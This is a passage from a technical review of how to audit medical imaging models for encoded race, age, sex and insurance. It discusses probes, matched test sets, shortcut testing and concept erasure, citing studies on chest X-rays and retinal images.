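Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays. They used three collections covering about 209,000 patients in total: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. When tested on new patients from the collection they were trained on, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and white patients.

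They then tested each network on the two collections it had not seen, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.91 and 0.98. (The paper's summary gives 0.99 as the top of this range, but that figure comes from an internal test.) The lowest scores were for Asian patients at Emory, who make up less than 4% of patients there. A cue peculiar to one hospital, such as its style of left-right marker, would not have helped the network on the other collections, though a habit common to American hospitals might have. Networks could also read race from other kinds of image, with AUCs of 0.81 for mammograms, 0.87 for hand X-rays and 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from outside hospitals.

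Radiologists have generally assumed that they cannot see race in an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, labelled the patient's sex, age and race on 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers from each sex, age group and race. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the frozen features of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports. The probe reached an AUC of 0.78 for predicting whether a patient was Black and 0.92 for predicting sex.

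This comparison favours the probe, which had labelled examples to learn from, while the radiologists had no practice. With practice they might improve.

### Testing the suspected explanations

Gichoya and colleagues listed factors that might reveal a patient's race and trained classifiers on each factor without the image. The table shows the AUCs for Black patients.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
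|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.57 in CheXpert |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The whole chest X-ray | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The combined test matters most because weak cues add up. Here, the listed factors together reach an AUC of only 0.65, far short of 0.95. By the formula for weak cues, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a distance between the groups of about 0.54 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.95 to about 2.3. Squared distances add for independent cues, so the listed factors would account for only about a twentieth of the squared distance between the groups.

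A classifier that predicts race from recorded facts alone can understate how much a factor such as disease explains. Disease labels record which conditions a patient has but not how severe they are, and severity may show in the image. It is therefore useful to also hold the factor fixed and test whether race can still be predicted from the image. Among patients with no recorded disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95. Within bands of body-mass index, it stayed between 0.92 and 0.99.

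When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with equal disease distribution, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and the smaller training set may explain much of the drop, but disease may also contribute more to the network's predictions than the labels suggest.

*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* raises the possibility that models detect race through general health, which differs between racial groups. If those differences came from years of hardship and poorer care, models should detect race more accurately in older patients, but Gichoya and colleagues found no appreciable difference in accuracy between age groups.

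### Filtering, cropping and masking

Gichoya and colleagues filtered and shrank the images to locate the signal. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes. Networks trained on such images kept a high AUC until the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter does the opposite, and the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.

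Bone density was an obvious possible cue, since it is higher on average in Black patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert, though the researchers concede that some trace of bone may have remained.

An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, gives figures for different parts of the image. They divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blanking out any one square left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling white patients from others. They then trained networks on one square at a time:

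| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Most of the squares carry much of the signal, but they duplicate one another, so an auditor who had only blanked them out might have concluded that none of them mattered. Blanking out a region tests only whether it is necessary, so an auditor also has to isolate the region to test whether it is sufficient.

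Retraining the probe on the altered images gives a fairer test of whether the signal is present, because a network that has never seen a noisy or partly covered image may fail on it because it is unfamiliar, even if the signal is still there. The researchers retrained for the filters and the grid. For added noise and blur, Banerjee and colleagues altered only the test images, and the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 for blur. They also covered the regions that a heat map had marked as most important to the prediction, again without retraining, and Gichoya and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.67 for that test.

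### How much comes from the way hospitals take the images

Gichoya and colleagues could not find a specific feature that explained their results. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter traced part of the signal to imaging settings. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Sutariya and Petersen describe such settings, including the view, as major contributors to race recognition.

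The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. For a back-to-front image, the patient usually stands with their chest against the detector. Front-to-back images make the heart look larger, and they often come from portable machines that staff wheel to patients too ill to stand. A supplementary table in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) covers about 141,000 chest X-rays. The share taken front to back was 75.9% for white patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic or Latino patients.

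These differences are small, so a classifier given only the view would separate Black from white patients with an AUC of about 0.54. But the view can still help a network a great deal, just as a photograph's exposure can help reveal sex from a retina. How large a heart looks depends partly on whether the image was taken front to back or back to front, and a network that can detect the view can correct for this.

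A model may also infer race from brightness. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Burns and colleagues showing that a model can identify race from the counts of pixels at each grey level, with all the structure of the image removed. Exposure settings and denser tissue would both change those counts.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, go further and conclude that models tell racial groups apart by how staff acquire the images rather than by anatomy. RadDiff is an AI system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. In tests with known answers, its first suggestion was right 47% of the time overall and 23% of the time on the hardest pairs, so it is too unreliable to rule out anatomy.

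Imaging settings seem to explain only part of the signal, and nobody has established how large a part. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when they trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. Their networks also did better than chance on photographs of X-rays, though worse than on the originals. An auditor can better estimate the effect of imaging settings by recording the view, machine and ward for every image and repeating the probe within each view.

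### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

A model can also predict attributes that are not features of the body. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, predicted whether American patients had public or private insurance, a rough indicator of wealth. Public insurance here meant Medicaid, for people with low incomes, or Medicare, which covers nearly everyone from the age of 65.

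To rule out simpler explanations, Chen and colleagues used only patients under 65, so that age would not decide who had Medicare, and only frontal images labeled "no finding" that showed no tubes or other devices. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They trained three kinds of network on each collection. The best reached an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, a far weaker signal than the one for race. With two groups of equal size, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to guessing right about 64% of the time.

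As a control, the researchers gave every MIMIC-CXR image a random label and retrained the networks. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.51. This rules out some errors in the test procedure but is little evidence of where the signal comes from, because a classifier can predict random labels on new images only by luck.

The demographic control is more informative. Only 27% of Black patients in the MIMIC-CXR training set had private insurance, against 44% of white patients, so a network might infer race from the X-ray and use it to predict insurance. Chen and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to predict insurance from age, race and sex, without any image, and the best reached an AUC of 0.59. A network that inferred all three perfectly from the X-ray, and used nothing else, should do about as well, so it would not reach 0.70. However, they sorted patients into only three age bands, and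 finer differences in age might improve the prediction.

They also trained networks on white patients alone, so that race could not help the predictions. On MIMIC-CXR the best AUC hardly changed, at 0.70. On CheXpert it fell from 0.68 to 0.65, and the other two networks dropped to 0.58. The CheXpert training set had only about 2,500 images of white patients, which may account for the fall.

The signal was spread across the image, as it was for race. Chen and colleagues used the network that had an AUC of 0.67 on whole images and blanked out one square of a three-by-three grid at a time. The AUC stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. When they kept only one square, the AUC ranged from 0.59 for the bottom right to 0.64 for the top left. The upper two-thirds of the image held more of the signal than the bottom third.

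Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care leave faint traces in the body, but they accept that equipment and positioning could also contribute. The networks may also have detected poor health that no radiologist had labelled, because Americans under 65 who have Medicare mostly qualify through disability or kidney failure. Repeating the test without Medicare patients would help to check this. Testing each network on the other hospital's images would also help, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested within each collection, and a local practice could have produced either result.

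### Why presence is not reliance

All these networks were trained to predict race or insurance, but a network trained to diagnose disease might not retain the same information. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it and replaced its last layer with a new one that predicted race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that models are likely to pick up cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

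Barez and colleagues accept probes as a way to audit for sensitive information, but not as evidence that a model uses it. They explain that a layer can contain information that no later computation uses, perhaps left over from earlier processing.

Sutariya and Petersen repeated the experiment with the same type of network and got an AUC for race of only 0.64. They left out side views, kept one image per patient, rotated and flipped the training images to vary them, and tested on a sample balanced by race and disease. Any of these choices could have lowered the figure. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs made no difference on MIMIC-CXR, but on CheXpert it reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74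 to 0.70.

Even a high score may be weak evidence of what a model learned from its training. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic models as in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. That network had no reason to learn about race in X-rays, but its general-purpose image features contained enough detail for a probe to predict it. An auditor who finds race in a model's features should therefore also probe a network like this one and report both scores.

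Gichoya and colleagues are mostly careful on this point, and say that they did not establish any new disparity in performance. Yet they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. They base this on other studies that found disparities, but a disparity can arise without any use of race, for instance if a disease is harder to see in one group's images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that insurance information biases diagnosis, which only a test of reliance could settle.

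### What a failed probe leaves open

Before Gichoya and colleagues published their results, Jabbour and colleagues had predicted race from 1,296 chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). An auditor relying on that study would have reported a weak signal, perhaps none. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the AUC was low because Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on other collections and then adjusted only its last layers. The choice of network also affects the AUC. On the same MIMIC-CXR images, the three networks that Chen and colleagues used predicted insurance with AUCs of 0.62, 0.67 and 0.70.

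Prompting a model directly is an even weaker test. CheXzero accepts text, so Yang and colleagues had it match X-rays to statements about the patient's sex, age or race. The matches predicted these attributes less well than the linear probe did on the same model.

A linear probe can miss an attribute completely. Suppose two internal features, *h*₁ and *h*₂, are each +1 or −1 equally often, and a person belongs to group A exactly when the two match. Neither feature alone helps predict the group. The best-fitting linear probe gives both a weight of zero and has an AUC of 0.5, even though their product identifies the group every time.

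A linear probe can miss a serious disparity. If the model's score is *h*₁ + *h*₂, members of group A score +2 or −2 and everyone else scores 0. With a cut-off of 1, the model accepts half of group A and nobody else, even though the linear probe did not detect group membership. An auditor should therefore follow a failed linear probe with a more flexible one, using random labels to check that the flexible probe isn't just memorising.

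*Excess Separability* treats a single negative result as weak evidence that the attribute is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe could not read the attribute at the chosen point in the network. *Representation in large language models* treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong evidence, though still open to revision. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the probes were and how much data they had. The auditor should therefore report the types of probe, the layers and the number of cases along with the AUC and its confidence interval. It is useful to report that three kinds of network trained on 30,000 images did not detect race, but no probe can show that the model is blind to race.

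## Testing whether decisions rely on the attribute or on a shortcut

A probe can show that a model's features contain a patient's race or age, but an auditor has to intervene to test whether the model relies on them. The auditor can pick test cases in which the attribute no longer predicts the outcome, or remove some or all of the attribute from the features. If the model then does as well as before, it probably didn't need the attribute, but if it does worse, the auditor still has to find out why.

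### Matched test sets

Picking test cases is the simpler method because it doesn't require examining the model's internals. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its AUC on new patients was 0.78. Other models, trained on the same images to predict facts about the patient and the hospital, identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and often predicted correctly whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

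Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not raise the AUC.

To find out what the fracture model was using, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets and left the model unchanged. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with the most similar image without one, judged by a chosen list of variables. If the list includes the scanner, fractures become about equally common on every scanner, so a model that only recognises scanners does no better than chance. Matching should not affect the performance of a model that detects the fracture itself.

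| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body-mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have been unable to detect fractures. An auditor who matched only on age and sex would have passed the model.

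A second model, which Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched its test images in the same way, though on fewer variables. This is evidence against the explanation that matched controls are harder cases because they are older and their hips may look worse. Gale and colleagues had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed a fracture, against 3% in New York. They also used a separate network to crop each image to the hip joint, and kept the crop at 1,024 pixels across. The New York model had only 572 images of fractures to learn from, shrunk to 299 pixels, so it could probably learn to recognize the scanner much more easily than a thin crack in a bone.

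This kind of reliance can mislead a doctor even when the variable is a legitimate guide to risk. A radiologist who knows that the patient has just fallen, and then reads a high score that already reflects the fall, counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the model's score with patient data as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

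### Whether disease models use race

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows how a disease model's features can reveal race even if the model doesn't use it. To put the argument in symbols, suppose the model has two internal features, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and that its disease score depends only on *h*₁ + *h*₂, while race depends only on *h*₁ − *h*₂. A probe can then recover race exactly from the two features, but if the sum and the difference are independent, the disease score contains no information about race.

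Their experiments on CheXpert support the argument. A disease model trained only on white patients revealed race about as well (AUC 0.77 to 0.79) as one trained on all patients (0.78 to 0.80). An untrained network with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75.

Glocker and colleagues then compared error rates between racial groups. They set one cut-off for everyone, at which the model labelled 20% of patients with an abnormality as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, it made this mistake for 25% of Black patients and 19% of white patients. When they resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figures became 21% and 20%, so most of the gap had come from the makeup of the test set. But a gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On the resampled CheXpert test set, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients.

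Glocker and colleagues also examined the main directions in which the features varied. Black and white patients did not differ significantly along the direction that best separated ill from healthy patients, although the model's final scores for effusion did differ by race. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak link.

The later paper *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reported a less reassuring result for a foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain once and then adapt to many tasks. Along the main directions of its features, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or races showed a significant difference, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary disease model. Classifiers built on the foundation model were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting effusion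 in Black patients than their average across groups. The two findings are consistent with each other, but neither comparison changed the information about race in the model's features, so they don't show that one caused the other.

### Varying how much the model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about a patient's age their models encoded. They trained networks with shared internal layers and two outputs, one for disease and one for age. During training, errors in predicting age produce corrections to the shared layers, and the researchers multiplied these corrections by a number they chose. A positive number trains the shared layers to encode age better, and a negative one trains them to remove it. Five training runs at each of 25 settings produced 125 models that differed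 mainly in how much they encoded age.

For each model, they froze the shared layers, trained a new predictor of age and recorded its average error. The error could range from 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age. They also measured unfairness, meaning how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If the models' use of age causes the unfairness, models that are worse at predicting age should be fairer, so error and unfairness should be negatively correlated.

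Researchers tried this for effusion on three versions of a public chest X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They dropped images from one version to widen the age gap between patients with and without effusion, and from another to close it.

| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
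| Gap closed | Close to zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The experiment also shows that the presence of age information in a model is a poor measure of how much the model relies on it. Brown and colleagues compared models with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average disparity in performance was 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on the balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on the data with the widened gap.

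They applied the same method to race, using models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. Models that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.47), and some of the fairer models were just as accurate as the original. These results are better evidence of a racial shortcut than any probe could provide, though they concern a different diagnosis from those Glocker and colleagues examined.

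The result for a skin-disease model was less clear. The model encoded age, was much less sensitive to acne in older people, and was trained on data in which acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the rest. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not responsible, because the correlation was −0.18 and not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so it would be fairer to call the result unresolved.

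Shortcut testing requires the training data and enough computing power to train a network many times, so usually only the model's builders can do it. It tests a whole family of models trained in one way, so it cannot measure how strongly the model in use relies on age. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more broadly than most researchers. They include any use of an attribute that makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate, even if the attribute causes the disease.

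### Erasing the attribute from the features

Erasure removes from a model's internal features the directions that reveal an attribute. It needs far less computing, because the network stays frozen. To erase age, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record its features as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. Average the features of patients aged 60 or over, subtract the average for younger patients, and scale the result to length 1. This is the age direction, *d*.
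3. Subtract from each patient's features the part that lies along *d*: *x̃* = *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*.
4. Retrain the disease classifier on *x̃* and see how much AUC it has lost.

For example, with two features and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), a patient with features (2, 1) extends 2 units along *d*, and a patient with features (5, 5) extends 7. The subtraction leaves both at (0.8, −0.6). A classifier can no longer tell them apart, because they differed only in the apparent age that the model encodes along *d*.

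To erase several attributes, the auditor makes their directions perpendicular to one another, stacks them as the rows of a matrix *D*, and multiplies each patient's features by *P* = *I* − *D*ᵀ*D*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

This projection equalises the group averages along *d*, but it may move the features further than necessary. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes all covariance between the features and the attribute while changing the features as little as possible. No linear classifier can then predict the attribute from the features better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula. LEACE rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the attribute, and undoes the rescaling.

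If the auditor knows each patient's attribute, there is a simpler version:

*x′* = *x* − Σ*ₓz* Σ*zz*⁻¹ (*z* − *z̄*).

Here *z* is the attribute, *z̄* is its average, Σ*ₓz* is its covariance with each feature and Σ*zz* is its variance. The formula is ordinary regression. If a feature rises by 0.02 for each year of age and the average age is 50, the formula subtracts 0.4 from that feature for a 70-year-old patient.

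In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar regression to erase 24 attributes, one at a time, from the features of six pretrained models. They tested the effect on ten findings in 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR.

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average loss of AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
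| Sex | 0.94 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the loss. How well a probe could read the attribute added less than one percentage point. Age, which is both readable and associated with many chest diseases, had a loss of 0.012.

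Erasing race also barely changed the differences in accuracy between racial groups. The average gap between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look, along with noise from the smaller groups. When they erased age together with two heart conditions, the gaps between age groups did not narrow.

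By contrast, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that erasing linearly readable demographics reduced age gaps in underdiagnosis. Both results could be right, because underdiagnosis depends on where the cut-off lies and AUC does not. An auditor should therefore measure underdiagnosis as well as AUC.

Retraining the classifier after erasure, as Kim and colleagues did, can hide how much the original classifier relied on the attribute. The new classifier may replace the attribute with other cues that work nearly as well. If it does, its AUC will barely fall, even if the original used the attribute heavily. An auditor who has the finished model should also run it on the erased features without retraining and count how many decisions change.

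### Shortcut or overlap

When accuracy falls after erasure, the model may have been using the protected attribute as a shortcut, or the attribute and a legitimate signal may overlap, leaving similar traces in the data. For example, glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, is much more common in old age. A classifier that uses age as a shortcut gives older-looking retinas higher scores simply because more of the older people in its data have glaucoma, so it will flag healthy old people. The overlap arises because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so erasing age may also erase some of the visible signs of glaucoma.

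Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a test that combines matching with erasure. A shortcut works only while age predicts the diagnosis, so its contribution should vanish among patients of the same age. An overlap is in the image itself and should remain. The steps are:

1. Erase age and sex from all patients' features, retrain the disease classifier and record the loss of AUC as the full cost.
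2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age is within two years.
3. Retrain the classifier on these pairs alone, erase again and record the matched cost.
4. Give every patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, compute directions from these false labels, erase them and record the cost. Do this 20 times and take the average. This is the shuffled control.
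5. Subtract: excess cost = matched cost − average shuffled cost.
6. Repeat with 20 different random pairings.

The shuffled control is needed because deleting any two directions can damage a classifier. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, for instance, performance at detecting an enlarged heart fell by 0.023 in the matched test and 0.024 in the shuffled control, so the matched result does not show a large overlap.

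If the full cost was significant, an excess cost near zero indicates a shortcut. Sharma's rule counts a result as an overlap only if the excess is positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings and its average is too large to be a false alarm.

The clearest example is RETFound, a foundation model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, applied to PAPILA, a dataset of 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy ones in which the healthy patients are younger. Erasing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.057. Sharma divided the patients into three age bands (under 60, 60 to 69, and 70 or over) and found that 0.051 of the drop came from comparing patients in different bands and only 0.006 from comparing patients in the same band. Erasure made the classifier worse at ranking a 75-year-old with glaucoma above a healthy 45-year-old, but made little difference when both patients were in their sixties.

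Sharma could match 79 pairs, and only on age. In these pairs, erasure no longer lowered the AUC. It raised the AUC by 0.010 on average, while the shuffled control lowered it by 0.007, a difference of 0.017. Erasure did worse than the control in only 1 of 20 pairings. RETFound and the two other models tested on PAPILA still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on matched eyes, so they could also detect signs of glaucoma unrelated to age.

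Sharma uses "shortcut" for any accuracy that comes from age predicting the disease in the sample. The word is slightly harsh for the part of that accuracy that would hold in a clinic because glaucoma is more common in older people. In PAPILA, the choice of younger controls exaggerated the link between age and glaucoma.

### What matching on age alone would have missed

Sharma ran the test in 12 settings, which combined six models with two glaucoma datasets and two chest diseases. The number of settings that looked suspicious changed with each part Sharma added to the test.

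| Version of the test | Settings flagged, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Erasure on all patients | 12 |
| Matching on age, no shuffled control | 6 |
| Shuffled control added, one pairing | 2 |
| Twenty pairings | 4 |
| Matching on sex as well, where a cost remained | 0 |

The four settings in the second-to-last row would have been mistaken for biology. One was RETFound on ODIR-5K, a larger collection of retinal photographs, where age and glaucoma are only weakly related. The full performance drop was 0.022, of which 0.018 lay within age bands, which suggests an overlap. After matching on age, an excess drop of 0.008 remained, positive in 19 of 20 pairings. But when Sharma also matched on sex, the excess fell to 0.0003 and was positive in only 10. The classifier had been using sex, although a linear probe could predict sex from these features with an AUC of only 0.62.

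The other three settings used models that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Their excess losses of 0.002 to 0.008 also disappeared after matching on sex. The number of pairs fell only from 1,496 to 1,494, so a smaller sample cannot explain the change. An auditor should therefore match on every attribute that the erasure removes.

### Checking the test with planted signals

A test that never finds an overlap might be incapable of finding one. Sharma checked this by altering real data so that the right answer was known. First, Sharma kept all 316 glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and chose younger healthy controls, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. This change should not affect the excess cost after matching on age, and for RETFound that figure barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, while the full cost nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058.

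Sharma then created an overlap between disease and age by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease itself made an image look older to the model.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Full cost, retina | Excess cost, retina | Full cost, chest X-ray | Excess cost, chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
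| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The excess cost rises with the planted overlap in both cases, but only slightly in the retinal data, where the larger shift added 0.103 to the full cost and 0.008 to the excess cost. Sharma explains that the retrained classifier recovers much of the erased signal from other, correlated directions.

False alarms also limit the test. Sharma planted labels that depended on age only as a shortcut, using six random versions for each of two models. The test wrongly reported an overlap in three of the six versions for DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and in none for RETFound. The excess AUC losses in these false alarms reached 0.005, so Sharma does not count anything smaller as an overlap. By this standard, the test could not reliably detect the smaller of the two overlaps planted in the retinal data.

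After matching on both age and sex, every real excess cost was within 0.001 of zero. Sharma concludes that each cost is best explained as a shortcut. The evidence for this is good for the chest X-rays, where the planted overlaps were easy to detect, but weaker for the retinal models. If real overlaps shrink as much as the planted ones did, an overlap that accounted for half of RETFound's cost of 0.022 on ODIR-5K would produce an excess of about 0.001, far too small for the test to detect. The age bands separately support the PAPILA result.

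The size of the effect matters as well as its cause. For cataract, also in ODIR-5K, erasure lowered AUC by about 0.01, and the drop disappeared after matching, as it would if the models relied on a shortcut. But their AUC was about 0.97 on all patients and still 0.96 on matched ones, so Sharma reasonably describes the models as detecting cataract without depending on age.

### Auditing from scores alone

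A hospital that buys a model may see only its scores. If it also knows the patients' ages and diagnoses, it can calculate two statistics that Sharma proposes. The first is the rank correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. The second is

*D* = AUC on all patients − AUC on matched patients,

which measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on age differences. Badgeley and colleagues' test of the fracture model was a version of the second statistic with a longer list of variables, and gave a drop of 0.26.

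Among healthy eyes, the correlation between score and age was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the three models on PAPILA, and between 0.07 and 0.11 on ODIR-5K. Scores therefore rose with age, but the correlations don't explain why. If older healthy eyes share some features with diseased ones, that overlap would also raise their scores. Only the full test, which needs the model's features, can distinguish between the explanations.

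Sharma showed an ophthalmologist photographs of the ten healthy PAPILA eyes that the model scored highest for glaucoma and the ten it scored lowest. The ophthalmologist did not know the scores or the patients' ages. The high-scoring patients were 15 years older on average, but the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard sign of glaucoma, was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.37). The high-scoring photographs were also of poorer quality, so the model may have been responding partly to blur.

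The same statistics can reveal changes when a hospital or company fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data). Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of RETFound three times on each dataset.

| | AUC | Correlation of score and age in eyes without glaucoma | Drop in AUC on age-matched eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, before | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| PAPILA, after | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
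| ODIR-5K, before | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ODIR-5K, after | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning made the scores depend far more on age but left the AUC unchanged, so checking the AUC alone would have missed the shift. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved the model, including among patients of the same age. ODIR-5K is larger and less confounded by age, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Either way, an audit of the original model cannot be relied on for a fine-tuned one.

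### Where these tests fail

Matching uses up data quickly. PAPILA's 79 pairs were too few to match on sex as well, so a sex shortcut or a small overlap could have gone unnoticed. For DINOv2 on the same dataset, the drop in performance within age bands was 0.034, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.074, which is compatible with either no overlap or a large one. The problem is worst for small minorities, whose members may have no close match in the data.

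Linear erasure removes only the patterns that a linear probe can detect, so a more flexible probe can often still predict the attribute. After Sharma erased age from RETFound's ODIR-5K features, linear probes did no better than chance, but a small neural network could still predict whether a patient was 60 or over with an AUC of 0.72, the same as before erasure. In Kim and colleagues' study, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 after erasure.

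This does not necessarily invalidate the results for a linear disease classifier, which cannot use such patterns. Kim and colleagues also repeated the erasure for five attributes with a non-linear method. Heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least. But if the disease classifier is a neural network, the auditor should check the erased features with a probe at least as flexible as that network.

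Researchers are developing stronger forms of erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes one that removes non-linear traces gradually, so that users can see how much useful information they lose along the way. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests with three further kinds of probe. On a collection of biographies, the probes predicted gender correctly 54% to 57% of the time after erasure, compared with 53.7% for always choosing the more common gender. They still predicted profession correctly in about three-quarters of cases.

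*Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines how erasure across all patients can also miss a link that exists within each diagnosis. For example, a feature might be higher in women than in men among the sick, but lower in women among the healthy. These differences can cancel out overall, leaving LEACE nothing to remove. But missed diagnoses occur only among the sick, where the feature still separates the sexes. The auditor should therefore run the probes separately for patients with and without the disease.

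Finally, auditors can match only on variables that were recorded. Neither of the retinal datasets records ethnicity, and Sharma did not match on the hospital or the camera. Leaving out such variables could hide a model's heavy reliance on a shortcut. The hip-fracture model, for example, would have passed a test matched only on age and sex.

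## Finding out what the cue is

Erasure can show that a model's glaucoma scores depend on age without showing which marks on the retina carry that information. The cue is worth trying to identify because people can't easily judge whether it is legitimate until they know what it is. Knowing the cue also helps them predict failures. For example, a hospital that knows its model responds to left-right markers can expect errors when it buys new markers.

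### What heat maps compute

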